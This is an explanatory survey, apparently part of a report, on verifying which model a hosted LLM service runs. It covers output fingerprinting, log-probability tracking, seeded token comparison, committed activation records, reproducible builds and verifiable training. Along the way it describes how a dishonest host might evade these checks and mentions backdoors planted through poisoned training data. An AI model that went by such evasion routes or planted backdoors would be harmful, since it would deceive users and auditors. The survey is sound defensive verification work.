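
Bruckner's fingerprint consists of one-word answers to ten everyday requests, such as naming a color or a city or flipping a coin, in four languages. To verify a claim, he compares the service's answer frequencies with those of a trusted copy of the model. With the full set, he could choose a threshold at which the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors. With 240 questions, both error rates were 9.5%.

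Error rates like these are low enough for choosing which endpoints to investigate further, but too high for accusing a provider. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 run the wrong model. With a 7.3% error rate, the test catches about 46 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 69 of the other 950. Bruckner's substitutes were also mostly unrelated models, so a quantized copy would be harder to catch. Different hosts of the same model differed more than two samples from the same source did, and 10 of 34 pairs of hosts were further apart than some pairs of different models. Bruckner gives several innocent explanations for these differences, such as updated weights and disclosed quantization.

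### Output probabilities and changes over time

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its top few candidate tokens. These *log probabilities* carry far more information than the single token the model picked. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities of the first token of each reply. These vary from one request to the next because servers process requests in batches and spread them over different chips, so the researchers averaged the readings over 24 hours and compared each average with the next day's. In laboratory trials, comparing averages could detect a single further step of training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices.

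They found 37 likely changes, 34 of them to open-weight models, whose users might expect them to stay the same. They asked four of the companies about changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't show whether the weights, the software or the chips changed. It also works only where the service returns log probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter did.

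A later method from the same group needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. At a very low temperature, even a small change in the model can strongly affect which of the two it picks. If their scores are equal, the model picks each half the time at any temperature. If one score rises by 0.01, then at a temperature of 0.001 the model picks that token more than 99.99% of the time. The researchers find such prompts mostly by trying many short ones, and 78% of 131 endpoints had at least one.

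The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One change matched a public notice. On 29 January, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model twice the size. A customer who hadn't read the notice could have kept requesting the old model by name.

Border inputs are specific to each endpoint, and after a change the auditor may have to search for new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every endpoint.

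Log probabilities might also serve as a signature. According to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), each model's output probabilities satisfy a geometric constraint that can identify the model. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) describes another signature, based on how a model ranks its tokens, that changes completely if the weights change at all. It is still an open question whether someone without the model could forge either signature. The geometric signature also requires log probabilities, which few large providers offer.

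### Where these tests fail

Cai and colleagues tested most of these approaches against a provider that tries to save money without getting caught. Quantization defeated nearly all of them:

- *Text classifiers.* Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that recognized which of several models wrote a text about 98% of the time. Given a model and its 8-bit copy, the same kind of classifier was right about 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss.
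- *Benchmarks.* Scores barely moved, and not always downward. Llama 3 70B got 29.6% on the science questions of GPQA, and its 8-bit copy got 33.2%.
- *The similarity test.* Against 8-bit copies of smaller models, its power stayed below 20%. It did better on larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, its power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Numerical noise can also keep a service's answers from matching those of a local copy of the same model word for word, even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its top token. When Cai and colleagues compared the two using 100 prompts on two small models, the services' outputs never matched the local ones exactly. Log probabilities were more informative, but they also shifted between two types of chip and between two programs for running models. In a later, harsher version of the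 paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and conclude that noise in production makes tests based on log probabilities fail too.

Chauvin and colleagues succeeded with log probabilities because they compared an endpoint with itself a day earlier, so most of the noise was the same on both sides and averaging removed much of the rest. Cai and colleagues wanted to compare a service with a copy on other hardware, where a steady difference between chips looks just like a slightly different model, and taking more readings doesn't remove it.

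Cheap tests can still catch crude substitutions. Cai and colleagues' verdict concerns determined and fairly subtle cheating, which doesn't include replacing an expensive model with a small one from another family. Gao and colleagues' test almost always tells such models apart, and *API-TAIL* caught a model from another family nearly every time with 200 requests, even when that model answered only one in ten. These tests don't require the provider's agreement or new hardware, and a customer can run the simpler ones with a few hundred short questions. Bruckner claims only that his method makes undetected substitution more expensive.

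A casual user probably loses little from quantization that neither benchmarks nor statistical tests can detect. But these experiments mostly used short answers or multiple-choice questions, and Moonshot AI introduced much longer tests because short ones missed the damage. A user who paid for 16-bit weights and was served a quantized model also didn't get what they paid for, even if the two models score the same.

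### Whose answers are the reference?

Every test in this section compares the service with a reference the auditor already trusts. For an open-weight model, that reference can be a copy the auditor runs on their own machine from the published weights. The rank test and *API-TAIL* require such a copy because they score each answer with the model's internal probabilities. This works well for a model with 9 or 27 billion weights, but few customers could run the largest open-weight models themselves.

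For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service. A customer can check a reseller by comparing its answers with the developer's, and both LLMmap and Bruckner's method work this way, since they need only text. The developer's answers have to be recent, because a mismatch with older ones might only mean that the developer has updated the model. Many leading models also reason at length before they answer. Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning he couldn't switch off, because a first word given after long reasoning isn't comparable with one given without it.

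Nobody outside the company can check the developer's own service in the same way, because the model has no second source. Customers can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that an endpoint's behavior can change while the provider still considers it the same model. A developer that had served a model other than the one advertised from the first day would also pass every such comparison.

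## What can be checked when the weights are public?

Users can be surest which model is answering them when they run it on their own machine, which is possible only with open-weight models. They then have to check whether the file on their disk is the one the developer released, rather than which model a remote server is running.

### Checking the file

A user who downloads the weights can check them by computing each file's hash and comparing it with the one the developer published. However, an intruder who can replace a file on a download site can often replace the hash printed next to it. A digital signature solves this problem because the intruder can't forge one without the developer's secret key.

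*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing and checking models of any format and size. The team, from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, developed it in a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which later turned the tool's signature format into a standard.

The tool can use Sigstore, a public service for signing software. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user has to supply the model, the signature, the identity of the supposed signer, and the login provider that vouches for it. IBM, which signs Granite models this way, tells users to make sure their copy has no added, missing or altered files, and then to check for a particular IBM email address. Sigstore also records each signing in a public log, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*. A developer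 that signed a special version for one customer would therefore leave an entry that others could find.

A user who runs the checked file at home can be sure of most of what the model's name implies. The weights are the released ones, the user picks the precision and the system prompt, and nobody else can divert some of the requests or change the model later. But a developer can sign a model with hidden bad behavior as easily as a good one. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* lists training on poisoned data among the risks of open models, and comparing hashes wouldn't reveal it.

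The signature also covers only the exact file the developer signed. Anyone who runs a smaller, quantized copy has to make it from the checked original or trust whoever made it. Even a verified file can produce bad output in unsuitable software, as the vLLM engineer found with Kimi K2.

### Why most people still need a host

A model with 9 billion weights takes up 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each or 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits. A common data-center chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the user would need at least 7 chips to store the weights at 4 bits or 13 at 8 bits, with more memory for the conversation itself. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the weights of the most powerful models take up multiple terabytes, which would require dozens of these chips.

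Few people will buy that much hardware to ask a few questions a day. A host can spread the cost over thousands of customers, so most users of large open-weight models will keep relying on hosts. But because the weights are public, someone other than the host can check its answers by recomputing them.

Checking an answer takes less work than writing it. The host's model has to produce tokens one at a time, but a checker already has the whole answer, so it can run the prompt and answer through the model together and get scores at every position in one pass. Chips often process text three to five times faster this way, according to *DiFR*. If a model always gave the same output for the same input, the checker would only have to look for an exact match.

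### Why the same input gives different outputs

Random sampling is one reason outputs vary, but the host can remove that variation by setting the temperature to zero or by fixing the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. Outputs still vary after that. In one experiment that *DiFR* cites, researchers ran the same input 1,000 times at temperature zero through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and got 80 different outputs.

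The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits, and around 100,000,000 the numbers that it can represent are 8 apart. There is no 100,000,001, so the computer rounds it back to 100,000,000. The result of a sum then depends on the order:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1.$$

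Models usually run on 16-bit numbers, which are coarser still, and each step inside a model adds up thousands of them.

The order changes because of other people's requests. A server collects requests from several users into a *batch* and processes them together. The chip runs *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The size of the batch affects which kernel the server picks and how that kernel splits up a long sum. Willison quotes a post in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab calls this the main cause, because the batch size varies unpredictably with the load on the server. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

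A checker who recomputes an answer can get slightly different numbers from the host, even on an identical machine. Xin and colleagues point out that a host that reads 100 tokens and then writes 50 groups its sums differently from a checker that reads all 150 at once.

Many large models are also *mixtures of experts*. Parts of such a model consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can decide which one gets the token, and therefore which weights the calculation uses. An expert may also be able to take only a limited number of tokens per batch, so one user's text can affect which experts process another user's tokens.

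Most of these differences are too small to change which token the model picks. When one does change a token, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the answer may have little in common with the original.

### What exact repeatability costs

*Batch-invariant* kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of them in September 2025, and the developers of SGLang and vLLM, the two free serving programs, have since added repeatable modes based on the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a test in which the usual mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, while the repeatable mode always produced only one. Users can also attach a seed to each request, which makes the output repeatable at any temperature.

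Two newer systems aim for the same result with less overhead, and both keep the fast kernels. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch, while *Detent* fixes the few settings through which the batch influences the choice of kernel.

| System | Reported cost compared with normal serving | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 61.5% slower | LMSYS |
| SGLang's repeatable mode | 34.35% slower on average | LMSYS |
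| SGLang's repeatable mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times the time per token | Xin and colleagues |
| vLLM's repeatable mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times the time per token | Xin and colleagues |
| *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% slower | *BlockLock* |
| *Detent* | 4% to 17% more time per token | Xin and colleagues |

The two sets of figures for SGLang differ widely, partly because LMSYS tested a model with 8 billion weights on one chip, while Xin and colleagues ran larger models across four, which is closer to what a commercial host would use. The slowdown can also affect customers who never asked for repeatable answers. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed them forced the whole batch onto slower kernels and cut the batch's throughput by 56%.

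If *Detent*'s figures hold up elsewhere, cost will no longer be a good excuse for not checking. But exact repetition works only if the checker uses the same type of chip, software version and fixed settings as the host. Hosts would have to publish all of these, and an auditor of ten hosts might need ten different setups.

### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

*DiFR* accepts that the numbers will differ a little and measures whether they differ too much. Its main method, Token-DiFR, relies on a common way of drawing random tokens. The server adds a random number $g_i$, scaled by the temperature $T$, to the score $\ell_i$ of every token, and picks the token with the highest total. The seed determines all the random numbers. A checker who knows the seed can therefore work out which token the promised model should have picked. If the host returned token $t$, its score in the test is

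$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, and at $T=1$ the seed adds 0.3 to "yes" and 1.6 to "no". The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model should answer "no". $\delta$ is zero if the host returned "no" and $2.6 - 2.3 = 0.3$ if it returned "yes". A $\delta$ of 0.3 is far larger than rounding usually causes. The checker caps very large values and averages $\delta$ over many tokens.

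Rerunning the model with the same sampling seed and comparing tokens is a much stricter test than comparing distributions of answers. The promised model could plausibly answer either "yes" or "no" if the seed is unknown, but a known seed leaves an honest host almost no choice over which tokens to output. In the experiments, more than 98% of an honest host's tokens matched the checker's exactly. The host doesn't have to send any extra data.

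*DiFR* tests the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights and reports the results as an *AUC*, the chance that a batch of tokens from a misconfigured server scores higher than a batch from an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the hardest of the three, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999. Detecting a subtler way to save memory, storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens at 8 bits, took about 3,000 tokens. *DiFR* reports that the method can also detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank test couldn't do reliably. On a quantized model adjusted so that its answers looked right on average, a simpler test based on averages did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked.

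Very small changes are harder to detect when honest hosts use a mix of chips. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection of a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 reached an AUC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. A checker with the same chips and software as the host could detect the change with a few thousand tokens. The researchers left a widely used Hugging Face program out of the honest group because it deviated on this model about as much as the 8-bit storage did. They leave it to users to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

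A real audit requires the host to let customers set the seed and to disclose how it draws tokens. At temperature zero neither is necessary, because the model should always pick its top token. The researchers used temperature zero to compare five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit weights, and Silicon Flow's fit the 8-bit precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further off, though Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the gap. Hardly any ordinary customer sets the temperature to zero, however, so a dishonest host could serve the promised model only when someone does.

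Many hosts speed up generation by letting a small model draft several tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Token-DiFR also doesn't yet cover this method. The paper outlines how a checker might handle it but doesn't test the approach.

### Records of the model's internal state

When the host and the checker pick the same token, that token gives Token-DiFR no evidence. The model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, still differ slightly between the two, so comparing them gives more evidence per token.

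*TOPLOC* has the host record the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer, and their positions, while the model is writing. The host packs these into a compact record and sends it with the answer. The checker then runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations. Methods of this type typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token and don't need a shared seed.

*TOPLOC* is supposed to detect changes in precision. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect quantization, but that a threshold fitted to each model detects it from the same records. *DiFR*'s own variant, Activation-DiFR, shrinks the activations with a random projection and needed 25% to 75% less data for the same accuracy. It could detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens.

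Neither method shows which model generated the text. The record proves only what internal state the promised model would reach if it read the text, and such a record can also be made for text from another model. *DiFR* therefore recommends checking both the activations and the tokens when the stakes are high.

### Commit first, open later

A host might also answer its customers with a cheap model and run the promised one only to produce evidence for the check. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, criticizes an earlier method called SVIP for allowing this, because it collects the evidence after the host has answered.

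Several protocols from 2026 make the host commit to its record before it knows what the checker will ask. They usually do this with a *Merkle tree*. The host hashes every value in the record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. It sends the root with the answer. Later it can reveal any single value together with the few hashes that connect it to the root, about 20 for a record of a million values. It can't change the value without changing the root.

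Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use this to check a model without rerunning it:

1. After training, someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. The host answers a request and commits to every activation that it computed along the way.
3. The checker sends a random number, which selects a path through the network from one output back to the input.
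4. The host reveals the weights and activations along the path. At each point $j$, the checker tests whether
$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_{i} w_{ij}\,a_i\Big),$$
where the $a_i$ are the activations that feed into $j$, the $w_{ij}$ are the committed weights, and $\phi$ is a fixed function.

The researchers first considered testing a single random point instead of a path. But the activations of two different models tended to disagree only in the late layers, so a point in an early layer would usually pass even if the models differed. A path always includes the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the host can't alter.

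This method adds milliseconds of work for the host, while a full cryptographic proof, which covers every step of the calculation, adds minutes. In exchange, the checker gives up soundness, the guarantee that a false claim will almost never pass. The researchers have good evidence for a limited version of that guarantee, which is that the test detects a host that runs a clearly different model and commits to that model's activations. The test did so every time in their experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. Attempts to forge a consistent record in three different ways also failed, over millions of paths.

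A host that makes up its answer and record without running any particular model is much harder to catch. If it changes one activation in a layer of $N$, a random path has a $1/N$ chance of passing through that activation. With $N = 4{,}096$, the checker would need about 2,800 independent paths for an even chance of detection. Anchuri and colleagues leave full soundness for language models as an open problem. Their protocol also reveals some of the weights and activations, which doesn't matter much when the weights are public.

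Liu's protocol requires the host to commit to less. A *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network, translates the model's activations at one layer into a long list of mostly inactive features, and the host commits to the 32 strongest for each token. This added at most 2.1% to the running time in batches of 32 requests, and 18.5% for a single request. Liu tested 17 substitutes for models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights and detected all of them. None of 112 honest runs set off a false alarm, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.6%.

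A host can pass Liu's test by serving a substitute's answer and running the promised model alongside it to make the record. In Liu's setup this took 97% as long as honest service, so the host would save almost nothing. Liu measured this on only one system, and the saving could be larger on others because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can generate one. A small saving also deters only hosts that are trying to save money, and a host that wants to alter what people read may be willing to run both models.

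*TensorCommitments* (2026) reports similar overhead on a larger model. Making the proof added about 1% to the ten seconds that a model with 13 billion weights took to answer. Checking it took 12 milliseconds and didn't require a graphics processor. The proof doesn't show that the whole calculation was correct, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that the parts nobody checks may contain errors. That paper applies cryptographic proofs to a random sample of layers in models with up to 70 billion weights.

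### How many requests need checking?

A checker doesn't have to look at every request. Suppose it checks a randomly chosen share $s$ of them, and a check exposes a substituted answer with probability $d$. A host that cheats $m$ times goes undetected with probability

$$(1 - s\,d)^m.$$

Suppose a host receives a million requests a day and diverts 1% of them, or 10,000, while a checker reruns one request in a thousand. If each check is reliable ($d = 1$), the host's chance of going undetected that day is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Asking a single question repeatedly and counting the answers would take about 25,000 queries to detect a host that diverts 10% of its requests.

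The result depends heavily on $d$. If the host can forge its records so well that each check has only a 1-in-4,096 chance of exposing it, it gets through the same day undetected 99.8% of the time. Anchuri and colleagues argue that a low chance of detection per request may be enough when customers send huge numbers of requests or when the penalty is severe. That seems right for a host that replaces the model wholesale to save money, if the chance is a few percent rather than a few hundredths of a percent.

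If the check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, the day's 1,000 checks produce about ten false alarms, along with the ten answers that really came from the substitute. The checker therefore needs more evidence before accusing anyone. Exact repetition avoids this problem because any mismatch is a fault. This may be the best reason to use it despite the overhead.

Checking a random sample of answers offers little protection against a host that cheats only once. If one in a thousand answers is checked, a single altered answer escapes detection 99.9% of the time. Users who worry about targeted changes, rather than about a host cutting its costs, would need a check on every answer that matters to them.

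### Who runs the check, and what do they see?

A customer can rerun their own requests if they have access to a machine that can hold the model. For the largest models, this probably means paying a second host, which the customer then has to trust. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol for when two servers give different answers. It narrows the disagreement to a single step of the calculation, which the customer can check with little computation, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. It works as long as one of the two servers is honest.

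An auditor who checks on behalf of all users needs a record of what the host received and sent. The record has to be complete, or the host could leave out the requests on which it cheated. It also has to include users' private conversations, because the auditor needs the prompts to rerun them. Anjay Friedman of the research organization RAND led a discussion at the AViD workshop on how to log requests securely and comprehensively, but *AViD Workshop 2026* doesn't report a settled answer. Auditors can avoid the privacy problem by sending only their own prompts, but the check works only if the host can't distinguish those prompts from users' prompts.

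Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use cryptographic methods that let a host run a model on an encrypted prompt without seeing the text. They hide a few extra tokens at random places in the prompt. A trusted party has already computed the promised model's scores for these tokens, and the user compares the host's scores with them. The host can't tell which tokens are the test, so it has to run the promised model on all of them. With three test tokens added to a prompt of 100, the host's chance of guessing their positions is about 1 in 177,000. The extra tokens don't affect the answer, because the user blocks the model from connecting them to the rest of the prompt.

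On small Llama and Qwen models, the scores clearly separated honest hosts from dishonest ones. Rounding shifted the scores by at most 10.9 on the researchers' scale, while one further training step shifted them by at least 471 and 8-bit quantization by at least 3,499. The test often misses a host that processes almost all of the prompt. A host that skips one random token out of 103 passes 97% of the time, though it saves very little computation.

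Most of the extra computation comes from the encryption. A related protocol in the same paper was about 15 times as fast as a leading system for full cryptographic proofs on Llama-2-7B. Such proofs take thousands of times longer than ordinary inference, so the private version is probably still a hundred or more times slower than running the model normally. The check adds almost no computation for users who already use private inference, but it isn't a reason for others to start using private inference.

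Nearly all of these methods need the weights. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it trusts with a copy can rerun requests. *DiFR* suggests that developers check their own traffic this way, which would help them find bugs and insider tampering but wouldn't give customers any evidence.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a way to audit a model without a copy of its weights. The developer publishes a hash of its secret weights. With every answer, its server returns a commitment to the model's scores and stores about a kilobyte of data per token. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and the developer has to prove cryptographically that it computed those answers with the hashed weights. Outsiders could then learn that the model hasn't changed since the developer published the hash. To learn whether it was originally the advertised model, they would need someone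 they trust to have examined the same weights.

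## Can anyone rebuild the software and the model from their sources?

A hash can show that two files are identical, but not what they do. To learn what a program does, people read its *source code*, the text that programmers write. A compiler turns the source into a *binary*, machine instructions that almost nobody can read. A developer who publishes both still has to convince users that the binary came from that source.

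A *reproducible build* lets outsiders check that a binary was built from its published source. The developer publishes the source and the exact version of every tool that the build uses. Other people run the build on their own machines and compare hashes. If the hashes match, the binaries are identical bit for bit. Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into the binary, so developers have to find and remove every such cause.

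*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists Debian, Tails and NixOS, three versions of the Linux operating system, among the projects that have put substantial work into reproducible builds. These projects worry that an intruder might take over the server that builds their software. The published source would look fine, but every user would download a tampered binary. One honest person who rebuilds the software from source and compares the result with the download is enough to expose the tampering, so most users never have to build anything themselves.

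### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows why clean source code isn't enough to guarantee a clean program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler he had altered so that when it compiled Unix's login program, it added a secret password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the alteration. But people build each new version of a compiler with the old one, so Thompson made his compiler recognize when it was compiling a compiler and put its own alterations into the result. He could then delete them from the source. Compilers built this way from the clean source would still add the password, and nothing in the source of either program would reveal it.

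Reproducible builds don't catch a compiler that has been altered to add a secret password to a login program. If ten people rebuild the program with that compiler, they get ten identical binaries with the same secret password. One defense is to build the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then use the result to build the same source again. The final binary should match the official one exactly, and a mismatch may mean that the official compiler contains something its source doesn't. This works only if the unrelated compiler doesn't have the same flaw.

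Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that a similar flaw in a chip's built-in instructions would be almost impossible to detect. Few people can write all their own code, but reproducible builds still make an attack much harder. Instead of breaking into a single server, an attacker has to corrupt a tool that every rebuilder uses.

### The program that serves the model

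Some chips can report a hash of the program they have loaded. Without a reproducible build, an outsider can use the hash to detect that the program has changed, but can't tell what it does. It might have been sending every tenth request to a cheaper model all along. If the host publishes its source and the build is reproducible, anyone can read the source, build the program and compare its hash with the one the chip reported. The host doesn't have to publish the model's weights for this, so the developer of a closed model could do it too.

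Much of the source is already public, since vLLM and SGLang are open source. But a host usually adds its own code for routing, billing and filtering, and users need to see that code most of all. The hash also has to cover the settings and the weight files, not just the program. vLLM takes the weights and the displayed name as settings, so the program's hash is the same whether it serves Kimi K2 or a small Llama model under Kimi K2's name.

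Some of the program may have no public source. Software that runs models on NVIDIA's chips usually relies on NVIDIA's libraries, and the company publishes some of these only as binaries. Someone rebuilding the program can check that the host used the same binary as everyone else, but can't read its source code to see what it does. Somebody also has to read the source that is public, and read it again after every update.

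### Weights as a compiled program

A model's weights are more like a binary than source code, because nobody can read them and an automatic process produced them from other inputs. Hatta lists six inputs: the training code, the training data, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers drawn during training, the software tools and the hardware. People who have only the weights can run the model, but they can't check how the developer made it.

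The comparison isn't perfect, because programmers rarely edit a binary, while developers routinely adapt a model by training its released weights further. For that purpose the weights work well enough as a source, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether the developer trained on undisclosed data.

Most definitions of "open" AI don't guarantee that this kind of checking is possible. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published one for AI in October 2024. According to Hatta, it requires the code, the weights, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. That helps someone who wants to build on the work, but an auditor who ends up with slightly different weights can't tell whether the difference comes from the chips or from undisclosed data. The Linux Foundation's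 Model Openness Framework has a stricter top class, which covers 17 components, including the raw data and intermediate versions of the model. Hatta points out that even a release this complete doesn't guarantee that a rebuild will produce identical weights.

Several projects release their data and training recipe along with the weights, including OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions, Marin, and Pythia. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) say in *OPEN-1B* that someone with enough computing power could use these releases to train a similar model, but would end up with slightly different weights. No outsider appears to have reproduced a large language model's weights bit for bit.

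### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Many developers can't publish their training data because it contains personal information or copyrighted text that they aren't allowed to pass on. Retraining also costs about as much as the original training, so almost no one can afford it for the largest models.

An auditor with the data and the money would still face the rounding differences that make inference hard to repeat, and these differences matter more in training. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference carries over into every later step. *DASH* (2026) reports that ordinary kernels make *gradients*, the numbers that determine how each step changes the weights, differ by about 0.0001 from one run to the next.

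Most training software has a deterministic mode that removes this variation on one type of machine. Another type may still give different results, because chips differ in more than the order in which they add numbers. For example, some calculate $a \times b + c$ in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose two chips keep three significant digits and calculate $1.23 \times 1.23 - 1.51$. The product is 1.5129. A chip that rounds it to 1.51 before subtracting gets 0, while one that rounds only at the end gets 0.0029.

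Chips from different makers also produce different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary software may feed in the training text in a different order if the number of chips changes.

### Recording how the trainer rounded

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that produced identical weights on three types of NVIDIA chip. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most differences between chips, because they are in the last few digits. It fails when a result is close to the point where rounding switches direction. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, 0.4999 becomes 0 but 0.5001 becomes 1. The trainer logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor uses the log to round the same way.

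If the auditor's final weights still differ from the trainer's, the two parties can find the step where they first diverged. Each keeps hashes of the weights from throughout the training in a Merkle tree, and they repeatedly halve the range of steps that contains the first mismatch. With 80,000 recorded steps, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed step.

The method worked on an image classifier with 23 million weights and on further training of a language model with 117 million. It made training 1.2 to 1.4 times slower for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times slower for the auditor. The logs are a bigger problem, since they took up at least 91 megabytes per step for the image classifier and would fill about 7 terabytes over a full run of 100 passes through the data. The auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded decisions per step, but nobody could predict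 which ones.

The auditor also has to repeat the entire training and see both the data and the weights. All large models need training spread over many machines, which Srivastava and colleagues left to future work. They also considered a trainer that falsifies the log to choose among slightly different models, all trained on the agreed data. They argue that this choice isn't enough to plant a particular backdoor.

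### A run that anyone can check in pieces

Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights, is a much larger attempt. Its developer, Gensyn, wrote a library called RepOps that makes every calculation give the same bits on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. RepOps fixes the order of every sum and the points at which the chip rounds, and calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The order of the training text no longer depends on how many chips are used.

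Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens in 29.5 days, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips. It published the data, the training code, a copy of the model from every hundredth step and a hash for every step. An auditor's computer can do the work of all 48 chips one after another, add up the results in the same order and compare hashes. A single H100 would need roughly 15 to 22 minutes to check a typical step, and two to four years to check the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

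The volunteers can rule out tampering only if they check nearly every step. The run had 80,957 steps, and Donaghy and colleagues note that a few pieces of training data can be enough to create a backdoor. Checking a random sample would probably miss a single tampered step. Gensyn had to restart the run several times and got matching hashes on the steps it repeated, but the paper doesn't report that outsiders have checked the whole run.

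The paper also calls RepOps "proprietary". If auditors can't read its source, they have to rely on Gensyn's own program to check Gensyn's training, which is the problem Thompson described. Even a perfect audit shows only that the model came from the published data. That data consists of 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and someone may have planted harmful text in them before Gensyn collected them.

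Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility made training about five times as expensive as with well-optimized ordinary software. That estimate excludes the hash after each step. With hashing, training was 6.7 times slower than with the ordinary software, at about 169,000 tokens per second instead of 1,136,000. The expense also affected the model's quality. Gensyn trained Open-1B on a tenth as many tokens as OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, and Open-1B scored 25.4 on average on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B scored 31.9.

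### Proofs instead of repetition

A cryptographic proof of training would let others check a run without repeating it, and the developer could keep the data and weights secret, but such proofs take a long time to make. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems and reports that one of them, Kaizen, needs 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years, even though the classifier is less than a hundredth of Open-1B's size.

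In 2026, cryptographers produced such proofs for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, but only for *LoRA*, a method that adapts a finished model with little computation by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Proving one training step on a single example took between 122 and 249 seconds, and checking the proof took less than 4. For the smallest model, generating the proof took about 140 times as long as the training step. Proving a thousand such steps on the largest model would take nearly three days, which might be acceptable for a company that has to show a client how it adapted a model. The proof doesn't cover the training of the original weights.

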